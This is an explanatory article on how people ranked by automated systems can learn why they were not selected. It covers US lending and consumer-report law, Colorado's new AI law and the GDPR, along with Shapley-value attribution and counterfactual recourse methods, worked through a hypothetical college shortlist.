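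If the theory succeeds, applicants would mainly gain a chance to see and correct the information a vendor holds on them. According to Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that advises employers, an employer must give the applicant a copy of a consumer report and a summary of their rights before acting on the report. It must then wait a reasonable time, and if it still rejects the applicant because of information in the report, it must send a further notice. An applicant could therefore dispute a wrong job title before being rejected. But the employer would not have to explain why the score was low, so an applicant whose data was correct might learn little beyond the score.

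The parties disagree about what Eightfold does. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that it gathers data from social media profiles and other online sources. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold replied in a motion to dismiss that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the software analyses information applicants provide. On this view, it is no more a credit bureau than any other supplier of HR software. The source of the data matters because a dossier assembled from the web looks much more like a traditional consumer report than a score for a submitted CV does.

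The case began in a California state court and has since moved to federal court, according to Akin (2026). The plaintiffs also can't rely on current CFPB guidance. In 2024, the agency issued a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for hiring, but withdrew it on the same day as the two lending circulars.

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege discrimination by race, age and disability, so they need evidence about how whole groups fare. Kistler and Bhaumik don't need to show that Eightfold treated any group worse. CDF Labor Law's *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation* (2026) makes this contrast and describes the Eightfold lawsuit as a privacy case. A win in *Mobley* could change how software ranks people, but it would not by itself entitle each rejected applicant to a reason.

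In June 2026 the court in *Mobley* ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits, so the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado's new law goes further than the federal credit rules in one respect, because it expressly covers rankings in several fields, including education and employment. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's 2024 AI act and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

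The law applies when the output of an automated system is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Ranking people is one of the law's examples, so an organisation cannot avoid the law by having a person make the final choice. But the law excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. If Fay's college calculated its scores in a spreadsheet, it might have no duties to her under this law. If the officer simply invited the top four, Fay could argue that the spreadsheet needed no human analysis.

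If the law applies, the organisation must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days of the decision. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The organisation may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person that it is doing so. A college can provide all this through its existing procedures under federal student-records law.

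None of these items is a principal reason. The statement "We used a program to rank applicants by GPA, SAT and essay, and interviewed those at the top" might satisfy the law without telling Fay anything about her own result. The law mentions principal factors only when it requires that a person reviewing a decision have enough information to understand them.

Colorado's Attorney General must adopt rules on these notices by the law's start date, and those rules may add more detail. Draft rules published in August propose detailed standards for what the notices must contain (Byte Back, 2026). The Attorney General scheduled a public hearing on them for October 26, 2026. California also has rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy act, but they exempt some data that Colorado's law covers (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

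### What could Fay find out?

In the table, Fay is hypothetically a borrower under Regulation B and a job applicant under the FCRA, so that each law applies to her.

| Law | Does it cover a ranking that a person then uses? | What Fay could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes | Probably "SAT result", and perhaps "essay" |
| GDPR | Yes, if the person relies on it heavily enough | Her own marks, how the college used them and, arguably, the tie-break |
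| FCRA, if *Kistler* succeeds | Yes, if the score is a consumer report | A copy of the report about her |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes, if the ranking affected the outcome | That the college used a ranking, what part it played, and what kinds of data went into it |

None of these laws expressly requires the college to disclose the cut-off. The GDPR comes closest, because an explanation of what would have changed the result can reveal roughly what the cut-off was. If the college says that one more essay point would have been enough, and Fay knows that the essay counts for 20%, she can work out that an overall score of 4.4 would have got her in.

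Fay's right to learn how she compared with others is weaker still. A lender may choose its reasons by comparing an applicant with those who barely passed, but it does not have to show the applicant the comparison. Under the GDPR, Fay could ask an authority or a court to look at Eli's marks. It might let her see some of them after weighing his privacy against her interest in contesting the decision.

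Under Colorado's law, Fay would learn very little about why she lost to Eli, but she might have a better chance of changing the result. She could ask for a human review by someone with the power to overturn the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available evidence and may not simply default to the ranking. However, EPIC, a privacy group, points out that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so Fay could not sue if the college ignored her request.

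## How can a place in a ranking be divided among the features behind it?

Under Regulation B, the college could name either Kat's SAT result or her essay as the main reason for rejecting her, depending on whom it compared her with. Both answers come from multiplying a difference in marks by a weight. A learned ranker may have no such weights, and the same feature may matter a lot for one candidate and hardly at all for another. Researchers have therefore looked for a more general method of feature attribution, which means giving each feature a number for its share in an outcome. Several methods for rankings use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

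### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of people earn together. Suppose three people run a business, and we know what every smaller group of them would earn without the others. If they join one at a time, the earnings rise with each arrival by an amount that depends on who is already there. Each person's Shapley value is the average rise when they join, taken over every possible order of arrival.

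To explain a model, we put features in place of the people and the model's output in place of the earnings. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present, and n for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orders. A given feature comes first in two of them and last in two, so each of those positions has a weight of 1/3. It comes second, after one particular other feature, in only one order, which has a weight of 1/6.

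Under Shapley's rule, the shares add up to the whole difference, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and two features that always make the same difference get equal shares. If two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four conditions, which is the main argument for using it. But the conditions only cover how to divide v, so someone still has to decide which outcome v measures and what it means for a feature to be absent.

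### Which outcome, and how to remove a feature

The best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It divides up a model's prediction, which for a ranker is the score. ShaRP (Shapley Values for Rankings and Preferences), the method that Pliatsika and colleagues built for rankings, can divide up four outcomes:

- the candidate's score;
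- their rank;
- whether they are in the top-k, which counts as 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't;
- the order of two particular candidates.

The college's formula can't score an applicant who has no SAT result, so instead of removing a feature, ShaRP replaces its value with another candidate's. It keeps some of Kat's marks, fills in the others from someone else in the pool, puts this hybrid applicant in Kat's place, and ranks everyone again. It repeats this with marks from different people and averages the results. Leaving out Kat's SAT result therefore means using somebody else's, so every attribution contains a comparison with other people, whether or not the explanation includes that fact.

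Some hybrids may also be implausible, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years' experience. ShaRP reduces this problem a little by taking all the replacement values in a hybrid from the same person, whereas an older framework, QII, draws each value separately.

To compare two candidates, ShaRP takes the replacement values for one from the other. A person who asks "Why her and not me?" has already chosen the reference for this comparison. Pliatsika and colleagues point out that a single reference is normally hard to justify, because different references give different attributions and few datasets contain an obviously neutral case.

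### Why is Kat outside the top four?

Kat has marks of 5, 4 and 2 for GPA, SAT and essay, and Bob has 4, 5 and 5. The table shows all eight ways of making a hybrid applicant by taking each mark from either Kat or Bob. In each row, the hybrid replaces Kat and competes with the other seven applicants, including the real Bob.

| Marks kept from Kat | GPA, SAT, essay | Score | In top four if Kat wins ties? | In top four if Kat loses ties? |
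|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 5 | 4.6 | yes | yes |
| GPA | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | yes | yes |
| SAT | 4, 4, 5 | 4.2 | yes | no |
| Essay | 4, 5, 2 | 4.0 | no | no |
| GPA and SAT | 5, 4, 5 | 4.6 | yes | yes |
| GPA and essay | 5, 5, 2 | 4.4 | yes | yes |
| SAT and essay | 4, 4, 2 | 3.6 | no | no |
| All three | 5, 4, 2 | 4.0 | no | no |

The score is easy to divide because each mark changes it by the same amount, whatever order we add the marks in. Kat's GPA is one point better than Bob's, which adds 0.4. Her SAT result is one point worse (−0.4) and her essay is three points worse (−0.6). The total is −0.6, the difference between Kat's 4.0 and Bob's 4.6.

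For a place in the top four, the order in which features are swapped in matters. This example assumes that Kat wins ties. Swapping in her essay mark first moves the hybrid out of the top four, a change of −1 with a weight of 1/3. If only her GPA has already been swapped in, the hybrid stays in the top four, so the essay changes nothing. If only her SAT result has, the essay moves the hybrid out, with a weight of 1/6. If both have, the essay also moves it out, with a weight of 1/3. The essay's share is −1/3 − 1/6 − 1/3 = −5/6. The same procedure gives the other shares.

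| Outcome | GPA | SAT | Essay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Top four, Kat wins ties | +1/6 | −1/3 | −5/6 | −1 |
| Top four, Kat loses ties | +1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

If Kat wins ties, her essay is by far the main reason she was rejected, but if she loses them, her SAT result contributes just as much. The college breaks ties alphabetically, which puts Kat behind both Eli and Fay, so the bottom row applies.

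The tie rule affects Kat's explanation even though nobody else scored 4.0 and she is sixth under either rule. It does so only through the row that keeps just her SAT result, where a hypothetical applicant ties with Eli and Fay. A program that handled ties differently from the college would report Kat's rank and score correctly but misstate how much each feature contributed to her rank.

Her GPA and SAT contributions cancel out exactly when we explain her score, but when we explain whether she makes the top four, her SAT result hurts her twice as much as her GPA helps her. This holds under either tie rule, because extra points make no difference to a hybrid that is already in the top four or still too far behind to reach it.

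Reproducing this example with ShaRP would give contributions on a different scale. Pliatsika and colleagues measure a pair from the midpoint between the two outcomes, so they state that the contributions add up to half the difference. On that scale, the score contributions would total −0.3.

Bob is only one possible reference. If all seven other applicants take turns supplying the marks, as in ShaRP's standard method, and Kat loses ties, the shares for top-four membership are +0.17 for GPA, −0.26 for SAT and −0.33 for the essay. The essay again counts most against Kat. The shares add up to −3/7 because only three of the seven sets of marks (Bob's, Cal's and Dia's) would have got Kat in. Eli's marks would not have, since Kat would have tied with the real Eli and lost.

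The same thing makes the method useless for Fay's main question. With Eli as the reference, her GPA gets +1/2, her SAT result −1/2 and her essay 0. The total is zero because Fay would still be fifth, behind Eli, if she had Eli's marks. Alphabetical order separates them, but a Shapley value can only divide responsibility among the features included in the calculation, and this one doesn't include their names.

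### 189 computer science departments

Pliatsika and colleagues ran a larger test on data for 189 American computer science departments from CS Rankings, a website that ranks departments by their publications in AI, Systems, Theory and Interdisciplinary subjects. The scoring formula, given in the paper's full version, is a geometric mean that weights each area by its number of sub-areas, and Systems has 12 of the 27.

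Texas A&M University is 34th. By score, its Interdisciplinary work contributes most, followed by AI and Systems, and Theory counts against it. By rank, Systems leads, followed by AI and Interdisciplinary, and even Theory helps slightly. The contributions to rank are in places, and a negative number moves the department towards the top:

94.5 − 20.78 (Systems) − 19.52 (AI) − 18.71 (Interdisciplinary) − 1.95 (Theory) = 33.54

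The calculation starts from the middle of the list and ends about half a place from the department's actual rank. Pliatsika and colleagues attribute this difference to rounding. However, the average of the ranks from 1 to 189 is 95, also the figure in their appendix, and starting from 95 gives 34.04.

Score and rank attributions differ so much because a few departments have far higher scores than the rest. Scores run from about 1 to 18, but the average is 2.72, and more than 70% of departments are below it. A score attribution measures distance from that average. As a result, Pliatsika and colleagues found that from around 61st place every area counted against a department, even though a department in 61st place is ahead of two-thirds of the list. With rank attributions, this didn't happen until around 131st. Further down, the score attributions also became nearly identical, even for departments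 in quite different positions.

The paper then advises Texas A&M to concentrate on Interdisciplinary and AI to improve its score, and on Systems to improve its rank. This advice seems too strong. The contributions show how much the department gains from its present figures compared with having other departments' figures, not what it would gain by publishing more. For example, Kat's GPA is her only positive contribution, but it already equals the best in the pool. Also, only about two places separate Systems from Interdisciplinary, out of a total of 61.

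The comparisons between pairs are more convincing. Georgia Tech is fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford has higher figures in AI, Theory and Interdisciplinary. Georgia Tech's figure for Systems is 7.8 against Stanford's 5.4. In the comparison, that difference is worth five places to Georgia Tech and outweighs the rest. The University of Michigan has an even higher Systems figure, 9.0, but it comes seventh because it is weaker than Stanford in everything else. An administrator at Stanford could understand both results from the table of figures and one sentence about Systems.

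ShaRP requires only running a ranker and observing its output, so it also works on learned rankers. Pliatsika and colleagues trained two of them on simulated applicants to a moving company, with weight-lifting ability, sex and race as the features. In the simulation, black applicants had lower qualification scores than white applicants despite similar weight-lifting ability. One ranker made little use of sex, but race moved many applicants by roughly 400 places in a list of 2,000. The other used both, and in parts of the list sex and race largely determined rank while weight lifting hardly mattered. Making the training data fairer reduced these effects but did not remove them. This analysis is valuable to an auditor because the two rankers rejected people for different reasons despite being trained on the same applicants, and neither had a formula that anyone could read.

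### Could people read the explanations?

Pliatsika and colleagues also ran a usability study with thirteen people from their own institution: six PhD students, three postdocs, two professors and two research staff. Seven saw charts of contributions to rank and six saw charts of contributions to score. Each read an introduction to the charts, answered 22 questions and then joined a discussion.

| Questions about | Correct, rank charts | Correct, score charts |
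|---|---|---|
| One department | 90% | 86% |
| Why one department was above another | 57% | 36% |
| Trends across several departments | 43% | 54% |
| All 22 questions | 73% | 67% |

The overall gap is little more than one question per person. The authors call the evidence preliminary and plan a larger study. They think the score group did better on the trend questions because the answer to one of them was easier to see in the score charts.

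Fay's question to the college is of the kind in the second row, which people had trouble answering. When asked what was hurting the first department in a pair, nobody in the rank group answered correctly, yet their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. On another question, nobody in the score group answered correctly, and their confidence averaged 4.67. The participants were academics, mostly computer scientists, with an introduction to the charts in front of them. Rejected applicants would presumably find the same charts harder and might be just as confident in a wrong reading.

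People in the score group said they learned nothing about how the ranking worked from one chart and had to look at several. One participant remembered an "almost imperceptible" difference between two departments and wondered why one was above the other. A rejected applicant normally receives only their own explanation, so they could not compare it with other people's.

### Explaining a whole list, or a preference

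Much of the other work on explaining rankings comes from search engines, which rank documents for a query and whose developers often want to know why the whole list came out as it did. *RankingSHAP* (2024) and another method, RankSHAP, both use Shapley values for this. According to Pliatsika and colleagues, both change the same features in every document at once and measure the effect on the entire list, whereas ShaRP changes one candidate and keeps the others fixed. RankSHAP measures the effect with NDCG, a standard score for search results that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. In a user study, people could use RankSHAP's attributions to reorder documents and estimate the query fairly well.

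Rank-LIME, which Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan published in 2023, adapts a different technique, called LIME. LIME fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to a complicated model's behaviour around one case and uses the simple model as the explanation.

Explaining the whole list can give a very different answer from explaining one person's place in it. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the Shapley value divides responsibility among whole columns of a table. Removing a column means ignoring it for everybody, and one way to measure the effect is to check whether the top-k changes. The college's top four stay the same if it ignores the essay, because the first six applicants then tie and alphabetical order puts Bob, Cal, Dia and Eli on top. They also stay the same if it uses the SAT alone, the essay alone,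 or those two together. Only GPA alone, or GPA with the essay, produces a different four. The essay therefore gets a share of zero, the SAT gets +1/2 and GPA gets −1/2.

This is a correct answer to a question about the list, but it would be an absurd answer to give Kat, because a better essay would have got her an interview. It also conflicts with the claim by Pliatsika and colleagues that the essay matters most to this ranking. Ignoring a mark can look harmless here because the alphabetical tie-break happens to favour the four who won anyway.

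*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) introduced PREF-SHAP, which explains learned preferences between pairs of items. If a model scores each item separately and prefers the one with the higher score, its preference can be explained simply by subtracting the attributions for one item's score from those for the other's. But some preferences don't come from scores. In a sports league, team A may usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so no ranking can represent all three results.

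PREF-SHAP handles such cases by changing the same features in both items at once and seeing how the preference between them shifts. One of its experiments simulated matches in which the deciding feature depended on which kinds of item met. According to Pliatsika and colleagues, the work showed that attributions for separate scores can't explain such preferences. They left PREF-SHAP out of their own experiments because it only works with one specialised class of model.

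ShaRP is therefore the only one of these methods that can explain why Kat missed the top four. Its pairwise version can also explain why she lost to Bob, as could PREF-SHAP if the right kind of model had made the choice. The list methods would be more useful to the college when it reviews its formula.

### When is the exact answer affordable?

The college's ranking needs eight combinations because it uses three marks, and each extra feature doubles the number. In one of the tests by Pliatsika and colleagues, a model ranked 3,546 people from Alaska using ten items of census data, such as age, education and working hours. Computing exact rank attributions took about 33 minutes per person, so explaining everyone in turn would take roughly 80 days.

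Sampling replacement values from only 20 people, instead of using everyone else's, cut the time to about 45 seconds, and the contributions still added up almost exactly to the person's rank. Comparing two people took under three seconds even without sampling, because only one person supplies the replacement values.

Sampling can still change the reasons an explanation gives. With the university data, Pliatsika and colleagues compared the two leading features in the sampled and exact explanations. The average overlap was high, above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means they always matched, but a few departments must have got a different pair. If a letter gives an applicant two principal reasons, a small error in the numbers could change one of them.

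Standke and colleagues worked out mathematically which exact calculations are feasible. They mostly study how much the choice of each weight, rather than a candidate's marks, contributed to the result. Their small example has four records and two columns, and each column may count once or twice. The fourth record comes last under three of the four weightings, but first if only the second column counts twice. The decision to count the second column once therefore gets a share of −9/8 of a place in that record's position, and the same decision about the first column gets +3/8. Fay might like to see such a calculation, since a tiny change in the college's weights would have put her above Eli.

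If the number of features is fixed, a program can go through all the combinations and feasibly compute the exact answer in every case studied. If the number of features can grow, feasibility depends on what is being explained. For rankings by weighted sum, like the college's, a program can feasibly compute the exact contribution to someone's rank as long as the numbers are reasonably small whole numbers. No known method can feasibly compute the exact contribution to their place in the top-k. That problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, even if every entry in the table is 0 or 1.

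The proof shows why it is harder to compute how often someone makes the top four than to compute their average rank. A person's rank is one more than the number of rivals ahead of them. To find the average, a program can take each rival separately, work out how often that rival comes out ahead when the weights vary, and add up the results. To find how often someone is in the top four, it has to work out how often at least four rivals are ahead at the same time. It can't take the rivals separately for this, because their results all depend on the same weights.

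These limits apply to exact answers. Standke and colleagues also show that sampling can efficiently approximate the shares to within a fixed margin in every case. The margin matters more for small shares. An error of 0.01 hardly affects a share of −2/3, but it could reverse the sign of a share of 0.005, making a mark that helped slightly appear to have hurt.

### From numbers to sentences

Kat would find it hard to use "GPA +1/3, SAT −2/3, essay −2/3". The college would more likely write, "Your SAT result and your essay were the main reasons we could not offer you an interview." This matches the calculation and is much easier to read, but it leaves out that Kat's GPA helped her, and that the college compared her with Bob and counted ties against her. Without knowing the comparison and the tie rule, she can't tell why another equally careful calculation would have attributed most of the rejection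 to her essay.

Turning the shares into percentages would be worse. If Kat won ties, her essay's share would be −5/6, but it would be misleading to call the essay 83% of the reason for her rejection. The negative shares for her SAT and essay add up to less than −1, and her GPA's positive share brings the total back to −1. The −5/6 is also an average over different orders of swapping marks, most of which involve applicants who don't exist, so it doesn't mean that the essay cut her chances of an interview by 83%.

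Even with the full set of numbers, Kat can't tell whether improving one weak mark would have been enough or whether she needed to improve both. If two weak marks each get a share of −1/2, either could be true, because the Shapley value averages over the orders in which the marks change and is the same in both cases. Standke and colleagues list as an open question how well such shares match people's intuition about what contributed to a ranking. A mismatch seems likely here, because many people who read that their SAT result and their essay kept them out would conclude that they had to improve both.

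Kat was rejected, but the table of eight combinations shows that she would have got in with either Bob's SAT result or his essay mark, keeping her other marks the same. The college could tell her, "An SAT result of 5 would have been enough, and so would an essay mark of 5." It could write this from two rows of the table, without calculating any shares.

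## What would have had to be different for the person to be selected?

Telling Kat that an SAT result of 5 would have been enough gives her a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Unlike a list of Shapley values, it specifies a change that would have worked. If Kat can make that change and get in later, she has what researchers call recourse. The same statement is often used both to explain a rejection and to offer recourse, which causes confusion, because a 5 that would have been enough in this year's ranking may not be enough in next year's.

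### The smallest change that would have worked

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued for explaining an automated decision by describing what would have changed the result, ideally the smallest possible change to the person's data. Such an explanation describes the model, which may not reflect the world accurately. If a lender's model penalises old phones, "a newer phone would have got you the loan" is true, even though a newer phone wouldn't make the person better able to repay.

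Ustun, Spangher and Liu's *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) concentrates on changes a person could actually make, for models that add up weighted features as the college's formula does. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, write the general problem as a minimisation. Let x be a person's features, f(x) the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no), and c(x, x′) the cost of turning x into x′. The recommended x′ is the one that

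minimises c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = 1.

A ranking has no fixed pass mark, so for rankings they let f(x) be a score and change the condition to f(x′) ≥ s, where s is the score of the last person selected.

This formula gives bad advice when applied literally to the college. The last person selected is Eli, so s is 4.2. Fay already has 4.2, so under the formula she would not need to change anything. Kat might need to gain one essay point, but that would only bring her level with Eli. Because of the alphabetical rule, all the rejected applicants need to score above 4.2.

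Fay could have done that with one more point on either her essay or her SAT. Kat needed one more SAT point or two more essay points. Leo needed to improve at least two of his three marks, because raising any one of them to 5 would only have brought him to 4.2.

Which change is smallest depends on how we measure effort. Kat should work on her SAT if every point takes the same amount of work, but on her essay if an SAT point takes more than twice as much work as an essay point. Partly for this reason, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several different counterfactuals in many cases, not only the closest one. Kat knows better than the college which of the two changes she could manage.

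### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that counterfactuals are much like the reasons US lenders must give for denying credit. Both include only a few features, and both are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Kat can't directly raise her essay mark by two points. She can take a writing class or choose a better topic, but these may not raise it.

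A program also cannot compare the difficulty of different changes using only the distribution of features in the data. In the college's pool, essay marks are more spread out than SAT results, with standard deviations of 1 and about 0.66. Measured in standard deviations, one SAT point is as large a change as one and a half essay points. A program using this scale would advise Fay to improve her essay and Kat to improve her SAT, although they have the same SAT result. But the spread of marks among eight applicants does not show how long Kat would need to study.

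Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. If Kat gives up a part-time job to study for the SAT, for example, she may get her interview but then be unable to afford the college.

The remaining assumptions are that the model has only two possible outcomes, stays the same over time and is monotonic, meaning that a better mark never lowers an applicant's chances. The college's formula is monotonic, but a learned ranker may not be. It might rank an essay mark of 4 above a 5, so an applicant who did better than the advice required could be rejected.

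Barocas and colleagues also warn that these explanations give decision-makers unchecked power and involve a paradox about autonomy. Both problems could arise in Kat's case. The college decides which of her options to mention, and it can choose well only if it guesses or asks about her money, time and other plans. An explanation meant to protect her autonomy could therefore require the college to know a great deal about her life.

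### Counterfactuals for search results and recommendations

Much of the work on counterfactuals for rankings concerns search engines. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for the fewest sentences to delete from a document to push it out of the top k results. In their example, a fake news article about microchips in vaccines ranks third for the search "covid outbreak". Deleting the two sentences that contain both search words drops it to eleventh, outside the top ten.

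This explains why something is in the top k. At the college, Dia would learn that she would have lost her interview if she had scored one point less for GPA or SAT, but this wouldn't help Kat. The tool can also find a similar document that missed the cut. For the fake article, it found a near copy without the words "covid" and "outbreak". The equivalent for Dia is Fay's file, which differs from hers by one essay point, though the college could hardly show it to her.

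CREDENCE can also change the query instead of the document. Adding "5G" to the query moves the article to second place, and adding "5G microchip" moves it to first. For the college, the equivalent would be changing the weights. A tiny shift of weight from SAT to GPA would have got Fay in, which would interest an auditor because it attributes the rejection to the formula rather than to Fay.

Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, looked for words to add to documents that had missed the top ten. They chose the words using a simple model trained to predict whether a document would make the top ten for a given search. Adding these words improved a document's rank in about 70% of cases on average, ranging from 46% to 82% depending on the search model and the collection. Adding the search words missing from the document improved its rank in 34%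 to 63% of cases.

However, the researchers counted any rise in rank as a success, even if the document was still outside the top ten. An applicant who moves from 200th to 150th place would still miss a shortlist of ten. The method also adds words without improving the document, which in hiring would be like telling applicants which keywords to paste into their CVs.

In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) explained why one item ranks above another by looking for the smallest change that would reverse their order. They worked with recommender systems, which rank films or music for a user based on what that user has liked before. In one example, the system recommends *Alien* above *Braveheart*. If the user had not liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*, the order would have been reversed.

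Their most successful method overall found a reversal for 77% to 92% of users, depending on the dataset and the recommender. It had to remove 7 to 24 items on average, which is too many for a short explanation. Some reversals may be impossible because one item is so popular that no change to a single user's history would put it second. The researchers have not yet tested whether users find these explanations helpful.

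This method changes the history of the person who receives the list and leaves the ranked items as they are. If a hiring system learned from a recruiter's earlier choices, a similar method might find the choices that put Eli above Fay. Fay could fairly complain about those choices, but she couldn't change them herself.

### How secure is a place in the ranking?

A counterfactual can also show how much weight a rank deserves. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, describe a fictitious university that ranks first in a table based on publications. With four fewer publications in one field, it would rank third, but it would take a change of 17 publications to put it fourth. The top three are therefore nearly interchangeable, with a real gap below them. Campbell and Moskovitch call such a group a dense region.

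To measure local stability, someone decides how large a change in each feature is reasonable and how many places, k, the candidate's rank may move. (This k is unrelated to the k in top-k.) The stable zone contains the changes small enough to keep the candidate within k places of their original rank, whichever direction each feature moves in. Local stability is the share of reasonable changes that fall inside this zone.

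Suppose the college treats a change of up to one point in any mark as reasonable, allows fractions of a point and tolerates no change in rank. Osi is 0.8 points behind Leo. One extra point in each of GPA and SAT would only bring a tie, which Leo would win alphabetically, so Osi can overtake him only by improving all three marks. Osi's local stability is 23/24, or about 96%. Fay's and Eli's are both zero, because the slightest improvement in any of Fay's marks would put her above Eli, and the slightest drop in any of his would put him below her.

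The college can therefore be confident that Osi belongs in last place, but it doesn't have the same reason to be confident about fourth and fifth. Campbell and Moskovitch suggest that people choosing between near-equals might consider other factors instead of relying on the exact order, as an admissions officer could do with Eli and Fay.

Exact local stability is hard to compute in general, so the paper estimates it by trying many random changes to one candidate at a time while keeping the others fixed. The authors call keeping the others fixed a best case, because uncertainty about them would often make a rank less stable. For example, Fay needs only a small improvement to be selected because she is so close to the cut-off, but other people near it could overtake her just as easily. A learned ranker adds another risk, because the college might replace it with an equally accurate one that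 puts near-equal candidates in a different order.

### What happens if Fay and Kat both follow the advice?

If Fay and Kat both raise their essay marks to 4, they tie with Dia for two places, and Kat misses out again. Eli also loses his interview, although his marks haven't changed. He would lose it even if only Fay or only Kat improved.

The college could set them a higher target. The table shows what would happen under different advice if they improved only their essays and everyone else stayed the same.

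| Advice | Extra essay points needed | Who gets in | Who loses a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aim for the old cut-off, 4.2 | 1 (Kat) | Neither | Nobody |
| Only Fay aims for 4.4 | 1 | Fay | Eli |
| Only Kat aims for 4.4 | 2 | Kat | Eli |
| Both aim for 4.4 | 3 | Fay | Eli |
| Both aim for 4.6 | 5 | Fay and Kat | Dia and Eli |

Advising both to aim for 4.4 is wasteful, because Kat would gain two points without getting in. A target of 4.6 would get both in, but it takes five points of improvement instead of three. Advising only Fay requires the least improvement to get one of them in, but the college would have to keep quiet about Kat's chance for the sake of efficiency.

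*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) models this problem for large groups. Capacity is the fraction of people who can be accepted, and the original threshold is the score that lets in exactly this fraction. After people have followed their advice, the decision-maker keeps the scoring formula but sets an updated threshold that fills the same number of places. If several people tie at the updated threshold, a lottery decides between them. In a lottery, Dia, Fay and Kat would each have a two-thirds chance of getting one of the two places.

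Validity is the share of all initially rejected people who get in after the update, including those who received no advice. Cost is the average effort of the same people, including effort that led nowhere. The decision-maker chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, so as to minimise

cost − λ × validity

where a larger λ means accepting more effort in return for more successes. Each person also has a budget, the most effort they can make. People who can't reach even the original threshold within their budget get no advice.

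Jabbari tested this on four public datasets and two simulated populations. Advising everyone who could reach the original threshold to do so took effort but did not significantly improve validity over doing nothing. This is almost inevitable because the model assumes that the people already accepted compete again. They fill all the places, and their scores are at or above the original threshold, so anyone who only just reaches it ends up behind them, as Kat does in the first row of the table.

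Higher targets increased both validity and cost. One dataset, ACSIncome, contains census records for 195,665 people in California. Jabbari trained a model to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000, then ranked people by its scores and treated the top 40% as selected. With one type of scoring model and λ set to 10, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased validity from 9.6% to 51.4% and the average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. Setting the same target for everyone achieved about the same validity at a cost of 0.61, so tailoring the targets to each person wasted a lot of effort in this case.

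A validity of 51.4% means that just over half of the rejected people would gain a place, but the number of places did not change. The rejected people made up 60% of the group, so they would take about 31 of every 40 places, and roughly three-quarters of the people originally accepted must have lost theirs. In the model, those people do nothing to defend their places, though in practice many would presumably try.

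Choosing whom to advise can prevent wasted effort like Kat's. In one simulated population, Jabbari extended a selective policy's advice to everyone who could follow it. Validity rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%, while average wasted effort more than doubled. But this choice can also be unfair. On another income dataset, the method advised about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and men's chances improved about twice as much as women's. Jabbari notes that equity was not part of the objective.

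Most of the experiments assume that everyone follows the advice exactly. In a separate test on credit data, validity was 31.2% when everyone did so and 20.9% when half did. When only half acted, those who did had fewer rivals, but the group as a whole did less well. The model also covers only one round, has no new applicants, and allows fractional changes to categories, such as moving halfway from one occupation to another, which no real person could make. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for any real college, but the problem with aiming at the old threshold doesn't depend on them.

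### Applying again next year

At a real college, the people who got in usually don't apply again, and new applicants take their place. The example of Fay and Kat still works if next year's new applicants have the same marks as Bob, Cal, Dia and Eli, but their marks could easily be higher or lower.

Fonseca and colleagues simulated this kind of turnover in 2023. They started with 100 people competing for ten places. In each of 50 rounds, the ten winners left, the others received advice, and between eight and twelve newcomers joined. The researchers measured recourse reliability, which is the share of people who got in among those who acted on advice and reached the previous cut-off. If Fay and Kat both do so and only Fay gets in, reliability is 50%.

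When people either met their target exactly or did nothing, reliability tended to fall over time. It came close to zero when about half or more of the rejected people acted and at least nine newcomers arrived for every ten places. The cut-off hardly moved in these runs, but so many people had aimed for the same score that they often tied, and there were not enough places for them all. A college that checked only whether its cut-off had changed would miss this problem.

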